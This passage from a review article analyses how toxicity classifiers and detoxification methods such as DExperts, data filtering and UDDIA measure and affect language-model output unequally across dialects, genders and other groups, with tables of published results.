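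The most direct evidence on gaps comes from the test that used tweets in the two dialects as prompts. The human scores below are averages for 100 continuations per setting, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Toxicity probability, AAE / White-Aligned | Human score, AAE | Human score, White-Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 / 0.59 | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strictly filtered data | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

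Welbl and colleagues interpret these human scores as similar for the two dialects, but the data are too sparse to rule out a gap. For the original model, the human scores differ by 1 percentage point with a standard error of about 4.5, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −8 to +10 points. The classifier's gap looks much larger, but it compares the shares of prompts with at least one toxic text among 25 continuations. If the continuations were independent, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to toxic fractions of about 5.0 and 3.5 percent, a difference of 1.5 points. The human ratings are compatible with a difference of that size and also with none, so the gap could be an artefact, but the ratings do not establish that it is.

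The raters may also have been biased. Unlike the instructions Sap and colleagues gave, theirs did not draw attention to an author's dialect and race, so some raters may not have known that African Americans use certain offensive words harmlessly among themselves.

### Perspective API and its replacements

December 2026 is Perspective API's last month of service. Jigsaw set February 2026 as the deadline for access requests and is not helping users migrate to another tool.

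Perspective API's scores changed even while the service was available. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without giving users a way to keep the old version. Two studies that used Perspective API in different years may therefore report different gaps for the same outputs.

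Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on these texts to see where it differs from Perspective, but they will not be able to get Perspective scores for the output of new models.

No single scoring tool has become standard. Several recent studies use the Detoxify classifiers, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. For example, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one of them, unbiased-toxic-roberta, to score texts that language models refused to rewrite in a less toxic form. Using a fixed version avoids silent retraining, but its error rates may still differ between groups.

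A language model can also be asked whether a text is toxic. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) compares 56 models that had answered this question for HELM. The test had 1,000 online comments that mentioned Black people and 1,000 that mentioned white people. The gap is the absolute difference between the share of the first set that a model labeled toxic and the share of the second. The table shows some of the results, along with those for a judge that always answers "not toxic".

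| Judge | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not toxic" | 70.6% | 0 |
| text-ada-001 | 70.6% | 0.0 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-Instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 23.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.5% | 10.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51.4% | 1.3 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-Base 3B | 53.8% | 76.1 |

Since 29.4 percent of the comments were toxic, a judge that always answers "not toxic" is right 70.6 percent of the time and has no gap. Only 6 of the 56 models were more accurate than that. Four had exactly 70.6 percent accuracy and a gap of 0.0, which suggests they answered "not toxic" every time. A small gap therefore means little unless the judge can also tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

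Kher and colleagues assume that a fair judge would label equal shares of the two sets toxic. This is true only if equal shares are toxic, since otherwise even a perfectly accurate judge would produce a gap. The models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are a reason to interpret such gaps carefully rather than an estimate of their size today.

A judge's instructions can also remove its gap without making it more accurate. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, present FairToT, a method that changes the judge's prompt when its scores seem to depend too much on the group. They take a hateful sentence, replace the group with a placeholder, and ask a model how likely the sentence is to be hateful. Then they fill in different groups and ask again. The change in score from the placeholder version is the model's sensitivity to that group in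 that sentence. They use it to define two indicators:

- Sentence Fairness Variance (SFV) is the variance of the sensitivities across groups within one sentence, averaged over all sentences.
- Entity Fairness Dispersion (EFD) is the variance of the sensitivities to one group across sentences, averaged over all groups.

Only SFV detects a constant bias. If a judge added 0.2 to its score for every sentence about women and nothing for men, SFV would be above zero, but EFD would be zero because the sensitivity to each group never changes. Neither indicator shows which group gets the higher scores.

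In one test with GPT-3.5-Turbo on tweets from US extremist groups, FairToT reduced SFV from 0.113 to 0.0001 and EFD from 0.142 to 0.025. The first SFV corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.34 between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the new prompt includes instructions to keep scores for different groups within 0.02 of each other, and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to successive scores so that they are not identical. The variance of these three numbers is 0.000067, and 20 of the 21 SFV results for GPT-3.5-Turbo with FairToT are between 0.000066 and 0.000074, so the low SFV shows that the model followed the instructions. Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a judge that scored every sentence 0.5 would do perfectly on both SFV and EFD.

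### Prompts, decoding and length

Esiobu and colleagues tested the same models on several sets of prompts. Their bias score is the share of groups whose rate of toxic or negative text might be above the overall rate for that set of prompts. For BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, the score was 33 percent on the Regard templates, 52 percent on BOLD and 75 percent on AdvPromptSet. AdvPromptSet consists of sentences from online discussions that contain identity words and words linked to toxicity.

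Some of this variation may come from the scorer, because the templates were scored with a regard classifier and the other two sets with the ToxiGen classifier. That difference cannot explain why GPT2-XL and OPT-175B changed order between BOLD and the ToxiGen prompts, since both sets were scored with the ToxiGen classifier. GPT2-XL had a lower bias score than OPT-175B on BOLD (72 against 84 percent) but a higher one on the ToxiGen prompts (71 against 57 percent).

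Decoding settings, which control how a model picks the next token, also matter. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. Top-k sampling picks from the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Esiobu and colleagues ran LLaMa 7B with two combinations of these settings and got the following bias scores.

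| Prompts | Temperature 0.7, top-k 40 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| ToxiGen | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| AdvPromptSet | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| Regard | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| HolisticBiasR | 66.8% | 77.1% |

The second combination made the model look less biased on three sets of prompts and more biased on two. Several of these changes involve only a few groups. The ToxiGen percentages fit 14 groups, so the drop from 64.3 to 50.0 percent is a change from nine groups to seven. HolisticBiasR covers many more groups, so its increase of 10 points is harder to dismiss. Temperature and the sampling method changed together, so the experiment does not show which one caused the changes. The groups also cover attributes other than gender and race.

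When the scorer is a language model, its temperature also adds variation. With FairToT on a set of offensive tweets, Llama-3.1-8B had an SFV of 0.00006 at temperature 0, 0.0065 at 0.5 and 0.0020 at 1.0.

The length of the continuations can affect how well detoxification seems to work. The usual limit of 20 tokens can cut a word in the middle, leaving "ass" at the end of a harmless sentence. Welbl and colleagues repeated their automatic tests with up to 100 tokens and removed incomplete sentences. Strict data filtering reduced the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts by 61 percent for the short continuations and by 89 percent, from 0.37 to 0.04, for the long ones. Human and Perspective scores also tended to agree better on longer texts. These results are not broken down by group, but the gap would also change if cut-off words or missing context affected one group's texts more than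 another's.

### Separating a real gap from an artefact

There is good evidence that scorers can create gaps by wrongly marking harmless text as toxic more often for some groups than for others. As a model becomes less toxic, these mistakes make up a larger share of the text they flag. This is a serious problem for Yang and colleagues' results on DExperts, which rely on Perspective API both before and after a large fall in toxicity.

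But the model may be biased even if the scorer is too. Language models learn from the same kind of web text that gives classifiers their bias, and could easily learn to write more hostile text about some groups. Some evidence of this does not depend on a toxicity score. For example, Wyer and colleagues grouped texts by topic and found that several clusters about rape contained far more texts about women than expected from the number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues also report consistent differences between demographic groups across 24 common benchmarks and several scoring methods. If classifiers miss more of the hateful text about one group, the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

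The most reliable check is to have people label a sample of texts about each group, including texts that the classifier considered harmless. This gives estimates of s and f for each group, which researchers can use to correct the measured rate m:

t = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the last row of the false-positive example, this gives the correct 2 percent for both groups. But the correction requires a precise estimate of f. If the researchers put group A's false-positive rate at 5 percent instead of 6, the corrected toxicity rate would be 3.3 percent instead of 2. Reducing the standard error of f to 1 percentage point would take about 560 harmless texts per group, compared with the 100 texts per setting in the dialect test. The labels must also be fair, so the raters of AAE texts should include people who know the dialect.

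A simple way to test the gap is to score the same texts with several classifiers. If the gap disappears or reverses with another classifier, it is not a secure finding. Agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence, because many were trained on comments that Jigsaw released and can share the same errors. Classifiers still differ in how well they match human ratings. In the human study by Welbl and colleagues, a classifier they had trained on such comments agreed with people better than Perspective API did in seven of eight settings.

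Researchers can also mask identity words before scoring, for example by replacing "woman" and "man" with "person" in the continuations and changing the pronouns to match, and then recalculate the gap. A gap that remains means the rest of the text differs, while one that disappears probably came from the classifier's reaction to the identity words. Masking can also hide real toxicity, because some statements are hateful only because of the group they mention, and a slur has no neutral equivalent. Researchers can instead swap the groups in the finished text and score both versions. Since the language model has written nothing new, the difference between the scores measures the classifier's sensitivity to the group.

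Neither method works for dialect, which affects grammar and spelling throughout a text. The closest equivalent would be to translate the continuations into standard English, as Groenwold and colleagues did with their prompts, and score both versions. Speakers of AAE would still have to check that the translations were no more or less rude than the originals.

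## Why detoxification affects groups unequally

A biased toxicity classifier can distort detoxification as well as the measurement of toxicity. Most detoxification methods use a classifier, or the kind of labelled comments that train one, to decide what a model should stop writing. If the classifier treats harmless text about gay people or in African American English (AAE) as toxic, the method suppresses that text along with the abuse. Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues found clear signs of this in the quality of detoxified models. It is much less certain that a biased classifier also leaves more toxicity behind for some groups than for others.

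### From biased labels to a biased correction

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two biases already described in labelled comments. Annotators mistake AAE for toxic language, and identity words are more common in toxic comments. Better instructions for annotators could reduce the mistakes about dialect but would not remove the association with identity words, because many toxic comments do target minorities.

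Suppose that 10 percent of a million comments are toxic, and that the word "gay" occurs in 0.5 percent of the toxic comments and 0.1 percent of the others. The word then appears in 500 toxic comments and 900 harmless ones. Most comments that contain it are harmless, even though a toxic comment is five times as likely to contain it.

If the expert and anti-expert in DExperts have learned exactly these word frequencies, the expert gives "gay" one fifth of the probability that the anti-expert gives it. Before rescaling, the DExperts formula then reduces the word's probability to a fifth of its original value at a correction strength of α = 1 and to a twenty-fifth at α = 2, but leaves the probability of a word that is equally common in both kinds of comment unchanged. A stronger correction therefore widens the difference between the two words. Real models also use context, which should soften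 the penalty in clearly harmless sentences.

Other methods can inherit the same association. DAPT trains a model on non-toxic text, and if the labels are biased, this text contains too little AAE and too few mentions of minorities. PPLM steers generation away from whatever its classifier associates with toxicity, and data filtering deletes such text from the training data.

Welbl and colleagues filtered out documents with toxicity scores above thresholds of 0.2 or lower, although they consider 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for content moderation. Such low thresholds also remove documents that the classifier is only unsure about, and Perspective API's developers had not optimised their bias mitigation for scores in this range. In the same study, tweets in African-American English (AAE) had an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for tweets in White-Aligned English.

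A classifier can also miss abuse that contains none of the words it has learned to recognise. *Detoxification for LLM* has examples of both kinds of error. Its method, HSPD, uses a language model to rewrite hateful sentences before another model trains on them. In one sentence, the writer wanted to stab a Muslim family. The rewritten version no longer mentions their religion, but the writer still wants "to intervene harshly". In another, HSPD replaced an antisemitic slur but left the conspiracy theory in the training data, as "the Jews have taken control".

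### Lower quality for AAE and identity words

Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to the medium-sized GPT-2: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. All four methods used Civil Comments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels. The researchers excluded disputed comments, meaning those that 10 to 50 percent of the annotators had called toxic. GeDi combines the model's next-token probabilities with those of a smaller language model trained on the labelled comments. Output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

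They first measured perplexity on existing tweets. For dialect, they used the non-toxic tweet pairs from Groenwold and colleagues' dataset. For identity words, they collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that contained at least one of 26 words, such as "lesbian", "blacks", "latina" and "muslim". The list includes neither "women" nor "men", so the study does not compare them directly. These results exclude output filtering because it chooses among finished texts and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

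DAPT, PPLM and GeDi raised the perplexity of toxic tweets considerably, as intended, but they also raised it for harmless ones. The increase was larger for AAE and for tweets with identity words than for harmless tweets in White-Aligned English. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 4.3 for tweets with identity words and 2.1 for those in White-Aligned English. Some of the increase is probably unrelated to toxicity and arose because the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets. If AAE tweets differ more from the comments than other tweets do, this mismatch could also explain part of the difference between the dialects.

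Stronger detoxification made the inequality worse with every method. Xu and colleagues varied GeDi's strength parameter, ω. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for White-Aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting tested. That is an extreme case, in which the model has almost lost the ability to predict AAE. GeDi's default of ω = 30 made the perplexities nearly infinite, so the researchers used 0.3 for their main comparison.

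People also noticed the difference in quality. The researchers took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models add 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers then compared each pair of continuations, one from the original GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, on toxicity, fluency, style and topicality (how well the continuation kept to the subject).

All four methods made the output less toxic, but usually worse in other ways. More than 80 percent of annotators found GeDi's output less topical than the original model's, and every method except DAPT made the output less fluent. The results were consistently worse after AAE prompts than after White-Aligned ones. The largest drop was in topicality, where annotators preferred GeDi only half as often after AAE prompts. With 50 prompts per dialect, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but their direction matches the perplexity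 results.

One pair of prompts ends with a man saying that he may be a virgin. GeDi continued the White-Aligned version with an intelligible phrase, "so I said that she shouldn't wear", but continued the AAE version with the incoherent "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

Xu and colleagues argue that failures like this could force speakers of African American English to switch to standard English to get useful answers. They also see a drawback in avoiding identity words, citing Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

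### Unequal loss after data filtering

Welbl and colleagues tested how filtering the training data affected their 1.4-billion-parameter model. They measured loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so doubling the perplexity adds about 0.69 to the loss.

The texts about people were the gender and race sentences from BOLD. The dialect texts were 10,000 tweets from each of two groups, African American English (AAE) and White-Aligned English. The table shows the unfiltered model's loss and how the increase after data filtering compared between groups. The study reports these increases in charts rather than as numbers.

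| Text | Loss before filtering | Increase after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| About female actors | 3.414 | Larger than for men |
| About male actors | 3.412 | Smaller than for women |
| About Hispanic Americans | 3.46 | Largest of four ethnic groups |
| About European Americans | 3.68 | Smallest of four ethnic groups |
| Tweets in AAE | 5.53 | Larger than for White-Aligned English |
| Tweets in White-Aligned English | 4.77 | Smaller than for AAE |

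Before filtering, the model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, so the gap between them appeared only afterwards. Among the four ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering but the largest increase, so filtering did not simply magnify an existing weakness. Welbl and colleagues found a larger increase for Asian Americans than for African Americans, and both were between the increases for the other two groups.

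Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The original loss was 5.53 for African American English (AAE) and 4.77 for the comparison dialect, so perplexity was already about 2.1 times as high for AAE. AAE accounts for only 0.07 percent of the documents in C4, the model's training data.

Filtering raised the loss most on text with high toxicity scores. At the strictest threshold, loss rose by 0.17 on documents that scored below 0.1 and by 0.90 on documents that scored 0.5 or more. This fits the explanation that a model performs worse on text about a group when the classifier gives that text higher scores, although the study did not test whether the scores account for the differences between groups.

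Human raters saw little change in quality. For every method, the shares of continuations they considered grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt stayed within 4 percentage points of the original model's. This is compatible with the crowdworkers' results for GPT-2, because Welbl and colleagues used general web prompts and did not break down these ratings by group, so their averages could easily hide a problem with one dialect.

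A small difference in loss can also hide a large bias. Suppose that a filter accepts every text it considers harmless and accepts the others with probability ε. It then reduces the probability of any given text to no less than ε times its original value. For a text of n tokens, the increase in loss per token is therefore at most

−(ln ε) / n

If a filter rejected 99 of every 100 passages that mentioned women, ε would be 0.01. For passages of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.046 per token, which is less than a 5 percent increase in perplexity. But if 10 percent of the model's passages mentioned women before filtering, only about 0.1 percent would afterwards. The loss per token changes so little because the filter's penalty applies once per passage and is averaged over 100 tokens.

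Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits on the increase in loss for a filter that picks the least toxic of four outputs. The limits were 0.12 for text about men, 0.13 for text about women, and between 0.09 and 0.12 for the four ethnic groups. The formula shows why such similar numbers cannot establish that the groups are treated equally. A small difference in loss is only weak evidence that there is no bias, although a large difference is good evidence of bias.

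### Lost quality and leftover toxicity

Perplexity and loss mainly measure how much quality a model loses in detoxification. They show how well the model predicts text by or about a group, but not how often it still writes toxic text. For example, a model that never mentioned gay people would predict text about them badly but produce no toxic text about them.

A detoxification method that treats identity words as signs of toxicity can lower a model's toxicity score by suppressing harmless mentions of a group, while leaving less obvious abuse in place. For example, after training on texts from HSPD, LLaMA2-7B continued a hostile prompt about women with "it's a common belief that there are no 'good women'", which contains no swear word or slur.

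Nonsense can also pass for successful detoxification. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (Tian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in which its method removed toxic language. In both, the new continuation is "up the upcoming re-election", which a toxicity classifier would rate as non-toxic. It completes one of the sentences but makes no sense after the other, which is a string of insults.

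Lower output quality may also limit how strongly developers can detoxify a model. If a setting that works for White-Aligned English makes the output for AAE unusable, they have to choose a weaker setting or accept the unusable output. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

In the available figures, the effect of detoxification on toxicity varies much less by dialect than its effect on quality. Welbl and colleagues found that strict data filtering reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.66 to 0.39 after AAE prompts and from 0.58 to 0.34 after White-Aligned ones, a drop of about 41 percent in both cases. For toxicity probability, the odds ratio between the dialects was about 1.8 before filtering and 1.7 after. In the test by Yang and colleagues, DExperts also left the odds ratio almost unchanged.

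By these measures, detoxification was about equally effective for both dialects, and toxicity remained higher for AAE mostly because it started higher. However, both tests relied on Perspective API, so errors in its scores could hide a real difference between the dialects. Welbl and colleagues measured the change in loss for text about women and men and for text about ethnic groups, but they did not measure the remaining toxicity.

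### A translation system with similar results for men and women

If biased classifiers cause unequal detoxification, a detector that reacts equally to both genders should produce more equal results. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023) provide a test of this for machine translation in *ReSeTOX*. They wanted to reduce added toxicity, which is toxic words in a translation that have no counterpart in the original. For example, their system translated "dreadlocked grandfathers" into Spanish as grandfathers with breasts, using a vulgar word.

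ReSeTOX checks for added toxicity while the system generates a translation. When a detector finds some, ReSeTOX makes one small change to the values that control the system's attention to other words, then rescores the possible translations. The change lowers the expected toxicity while keeping the word probabilities close to the original ones. The translation system was a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200.

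García Gilabert and colleagues translated English template sentences from HolisticBias into 164 languages. They compared three groups of sentences, which used 12 female nouns (such as "grandmother"), 11 male nouns and 9 neutral nouns. Their main detector, ETOX, looks for words on a list of toxic terms in each language. The table shows the percentage of added toxicity that ReSeTOX removed. High-resource languages are those with at least a million sentences of translated text for training.

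| Nouns | All languages | Low-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 55.8% | 59.3% | 54.2% |
| Male | 57.2% | 53.7% | 58.9% |
| Neutral | 54.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% |

Overall, the results for female and male nouns differ by only 1.4 percentage points. The differences within each of the two language groups are larger but go in opposite directions, so neither gender has a consistent advantage. García Gilabert and colleagues attribute this to the word lists, which include every grammatical form of each toxic word and so should not favour one gender.

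Toxicity remained unequal after similar reductions for male and female nouns. The original system had added more toxicity to sentences with male nouns (48.2 percent) than to those with female nouns (32.2 percent). Applying the average reductions to these figures gives about 21 and 14 percent. The gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 7, but the ratio stays close to 1.5.

The result supports the idea that the choice of detector matters and that detoxification need not work better for one gender. However, it does not isolate the cause, because translation also differs from open-ended writing. The original sentence determines whom the translation is about, so the system cannot become less toxic simply by not mentioning women. It may still lose other information. In the example with dreadlocks, ReSeTOX removed the vulgar word but called the grandfathers "atrevidos" (daring).

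ETOX both guided the corrections and measured the results by gender, so both stages would miss any abuse not on its lists. Three Spanish speakers compared 200 translations and confirmed that ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity, but their judgments are not broken down by gender. A more direct test would repeat the gender comparison with a classifier trained on labelled comments in place of ETOX. García Gilabert and colleagues ran ReSeTOX with such a classifier, Detoxify, in six languages. It removed even more toxicity, but they did not report those results by gender.

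### Results by group in recent papers

Recent detoxification papers mostly report averages. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attention heads (parts of a model that combine information from different tokens) that contribute most to toxic output, then shifts their output away from patterns associated with toxic text. For LLaMA-3-8B, this lowered the average Detoxify score from 0.250 to 0.183 on sentences based on ToxiGen and from 0.299 to 0.214 on sentences based on another hate speech dataset.

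These sentences concern many groups, but Wang and colleagues don't report results for each one. A breakdown would be especially useful because the basic method makes the same shift for every prompt, so it could work best on abuse that resembles the average example and less well on abuse aimed at a particular group. A second version, which adapts the shift to similar examples, lowered the ToxiGen score slightly further, to 0.173. It is unknown whether this version also made the effect more equal across groups.

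Tian and colleagues also report only averages. They trained a small model on safe text and mixed its final internal representation with that of a larger model. On 1,199 difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the average toxicity of four models based on Llama 2 7B fell by 0.01 to 3.28 points on a 100-point scale. Because these changes are so small, even a complete breakdown by group would probably reveal little about unequal detoxification.

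*Detoxification for LLM* only partly breaks down toxicity by group. HSPD's training data covered hate speech about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, but not disability. The paper used Detoxify to measure toxicity probability after ToxiGen prompts, separately for the four covered categories combined and for disability.

| Model | Four categories, before and after | Reduction | Disability, before and after | Reduction |
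|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54, 0.18 | 67% | 0.40, 0.19 | 53% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59, 0.16 | 73% | 0.55, 0.18 | 67% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79, 0.16 | 80% | 0.84, 0.19 | 77% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59, 0.13 | 78% | 0.56, 0.15 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39, 0.20 | 49% | 0.41, 0.25 | 39% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55, 0.20 | 64% | 0.54, 0.24 | 56% |

HSPD also reduced toxicity after prompts about disability, but by a smaller percentage than for the other groups in all six models. Before detoxification, GPT2-XL produced toxic text much less often after prompts about disability than after prompts about the other groups. Afterward, it did so slightly more often. The odds of toxic output also fell by a smaller factor for disability in every model except OPT-6.7B. This suggests that a detoxification method works better for groups that its training data covers.

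The same paper's tests of UNIDETOX, which trains models on synthetic non-toxic text, complicate that explanation. In the first four models in the table, UNIDETOX reduced toxicity by a larger percentage for disability than for any other category. So some of the difference may depend on the method or on how easy each category is to detoxify.

Another of the paper's measures has its own bias. To see whether GPT2-XL used toxic words less often, the researchers counted 50 word stems characteristic of the original hate speech, which include slurs and swear words but also "black", "gay" and "jews". These stems became 40 percent less frequent after prompts in the four covered categories, which the researchers treat as a sign of success. A model could get part of that reduction by mentioning Black, gay or Jewish people less often, even in harmless sentences.

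The paper's figures combine gender and race with religion and sexual orientation, so readers cannot tell whether HSPD worked equally well for women and men, or for different racial groups. ToxiGen's prompts target specific groups, so toxicity rates could be calculated for each group without new prompts.

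## A method that reduces toxicity and group differences together

DAPT, PPLM and DExperts steer a model away from text based on its toxicity alone. At the machine learning conference ICLR 2023, Yang and colleagues presented UDDIA (Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing based on Inference-time Adaptive optimization), a method intended to reduce both toxicity and differences between groups. UDDIA adjusts a small part of the model while the model generates text. In their gender test, it lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 71.4 to 10.0 percent, more than any other method they tried, and the toxicity difference from 20.6 to 15.4 percent. The fall in toxicity is far too large to be chance, but the smaller difference is not strong evidence of more equal treatment. In their dialect test, the gap between the group averages widened.

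### One objective for toxicity and group

UDDIA treats toxicity as one more attribute alongside gender and race. For each attribute a, it tries to reduce the mutual information between a and the next token x. Mutual information measures how much one of the two reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. For an attribute with two values, 0 and 1, it is

α KL(p(x | a = 0) ‖ p(x)) + (1 − α) KL(p(x | a = 1) ‖ p(x))

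Here p(x) is the model's probability for the token, and p(x | a = 0) is the token's probability in text with attribute value 0. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The prior, α, is the weight of value 0. The p(x) that makes the sum smallest is the weighted average

α p(x | a = 0) + (1 − α) p(x | a = 1)

so the choice of α determines what the correction does.

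For gender, α is 0.5, so the formula equalises the groups. If "nurse" makes up 0.6 percent of the tokens in text about women and 0.2 percent in text about men, the target is 0.4 percent. For toxicity, the same formula suppresses toxic text because the prior for toxic text is close to zero. If a swear word makes up 0.1 percent of the tokens in toxic text and 0.001 percent in other text, the target is about 0.001 percent.

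This version considers each token alone. UDDIA adds a context term, which compares the attribute predicted from the token alone with the attribute predicted from the token and the preceding text. When Yang and colleagues removed this term in a test of GPT2-base, the smallest GPT-2, on gender templates, a combined score for differences in regard, sentiment and toxicity rose from 2.13 to 3.06.

UDDIA has a loss for gender and a loss for toxicity, but no term that compares the toxicity of text about women with that of text about men. The effect of these losses on the toxicity gap depends on how gender and toxicity are related.

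### The independence assumption

To handle several attributes, UDDIA adds up their losses. Yang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the attributes are independent. For gender g and toxicity t, the exact relation is

I(x; g, t) = I(x; g) + I(x; t) − I(g; t) + I(g; t | x)

and UDDIA minimises only I(x; g) and I(x; t).

I(g; t) is the mutual information between gender and toxicity. In a model's output, it is zero only if text about women is toxic as often as text about men, so that there is no toxicity gap. The assumption that it is zero therefore fails whenever there is a gap to correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence describes how text ought to be rather than how it is in existing collections.

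The term I(g; t | x) is the dependence between gender and toxicity that remains for a given token. For example, a word could be equally common in text about women and text about men, and equally common in toxic and non-toxic text, but be toxic mainly when the subject is a woman. Neither of UDDIA's losses would correct this word if it were considered in isolation. The toxicity classifier also reads the preceding text, so it may still catch the toxic uses. Yang and colleagues derived a correction for dependent attributes but did not test it. The correction requires an extra classifier that estimates one attribute from the token and the other attribute.

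The assumption would matter less if UDDIA fully reached its goal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *LIDAO* that gender and toxicity are independent in the finished text if, at every step, the next token gives no new information about at least one of them. UDDIA aims for tokens that give no information about either, which is stricter than necessary and can make the text less fluent. But UDDIA does not reduce the two losses to zero, so the theorem does not guarantee equal toxicity.

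There is also some evidence that a single correction for gender or race may not suit every context. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes. Switching off features chosen by their contribution to the output worked well for stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name belonged to. For stereotypes about education, the same method increased the overall bias. The study did not concern toxicity, but its findings may be relevant to UDDIA, which uses the same representation of each group in all contexts.

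### Changing the model while it writes

To calculate its losses, UDDIA estimates how strongly a token signals each attribute. For gender, Yang and colleagues collected words for each group and found the main direction of each group's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model. A token's estimated probability of being female rises as its embedding becomes more similar to the female direction relative to the male one. With their settings, a token with a similarity of 0.3 to the female direction and 0.1 to the male direction has an 88 percent probability of being female.

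Race has no natural word pairs like "she" and "he", so most of the words for race are the names of people and places, such as "Lakisha", "Ellen" and "Korea". Yang and colleagues consider this a weaker signal.

UDDIA uses PPLM's classifier and loss to reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a step that lowers this loss also lowers their own objective. Because UDDIA uses this classifier, it may inherit the biases of classifiers trained on labelled comments.

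UDDIA then goes through these steps for each token:

1. The model reads the text so far and draws a provisional token.
2. UDDIA calculates the toxicity loss and adds the gender loss multiplied by 0.05, or the race loss multiplied by 0.06.
3. It takes one gradient step to reduce the total, changing only the bias terms in the upper layers of the model. Bias terms are constants that a layer adds to its results, and have nothing to do with social bias.
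4. The adjusted model draws the token that enters the text, and the bias terms return to their original values.

These small changes can still make the text disfluent, so UDDIA also has a mechanism called redo. UDDIA first adjusts the upper 18 of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers and measures the perplexity of the finished continuation under the original model. If the perplexity is above a threshold, such as 30, UDDIA generates a new continuation with three fewer layers adjusted. It repeats this until a continuation meets the threshold or no layers are left to adjust, and then returns the most fluent attempt.

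On 1,000 prompts with five continuations each, redo recovered the fluency lost in detoxification with UDDIA, lowering perplexity from 47.1 to 22.4. The toxicity probability rose only slightly, from 4.0 to 4.3 percent. In the gender test, however, UDDIA took 0.70 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for the unchanged model and 0.10 for DExperts.

Although UDDIA's own output has low perplexity, the adjusted model predicts ordinary text much worse than the original model does. On WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 22.8 for GPT-2 Large to 1,580 with UDDIA and 45,707 with DExperts. Redo cannot help in this test because the model scores a fixed text and generates nothing to rewrite.

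### The gender test

Yang and colleagues used the 175 gender-swapped pairs from *RealToxicityPrompts* to compare UDDIA with detoxification methods and with three methods that only aim at debiasing:

- Trigger searches for a string of tokens that makes regard for the groups more equal when it precedes the prompt. The search takes several hours.
- SelfDe, or self-debiasing, places "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:" before the prompt. It then lowers the probability of the tokens that this sentence made more likely.
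- A-INLP removes information about gender from the next-token distribution with a mathematical projection.

They also ran UDDIA with only its gender loss and with only its toxicity loss. The last three columns of the table, derived from the two percentages, show how many of the 175 pairs led to toxic text for both versions of the prompt, only one, or neither.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Toxicity difference | Both | Only one | Neither |
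|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 71.4% | 20.6% | 107 | 36 | 32 |
| Trigger | 40.9% | 24.6% | 50 | 43 | 82 |
| SelfDe | 60.0% | 29.7% | 79 | 52 | 44 |
| A-INLP | 36.0% | 35.4% | 32 | 62 | 81 |
| UDDIA, gender loss only | 40.0% | 30.9% | 43 | 54 | 78 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 20.0% | 17 | 35 | 123 |
| UDDIA, toxicity loss only | 28.3% | 24.6% | 28 | 43 | 104 |
| UDDIA, both losses | 10.0% | 15.4% | 4 | 27 | 144 |

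The counts are based on the inference that the toxicity difference is pairwise, meaning that it compares the two versions of each prompt. Yang and colleagues define it as the difference in toxicity probability but do not say whether they compared the two versions or the group averages, and an appendix gives general formulas for both. In their dialect test, which has the same column, the unchanged model's difference is 23.3 percent, but the group averages are only 10.4 points apart, so 23.3 percent cannot be the gap in averages. The gender test probably uses the same calculation.

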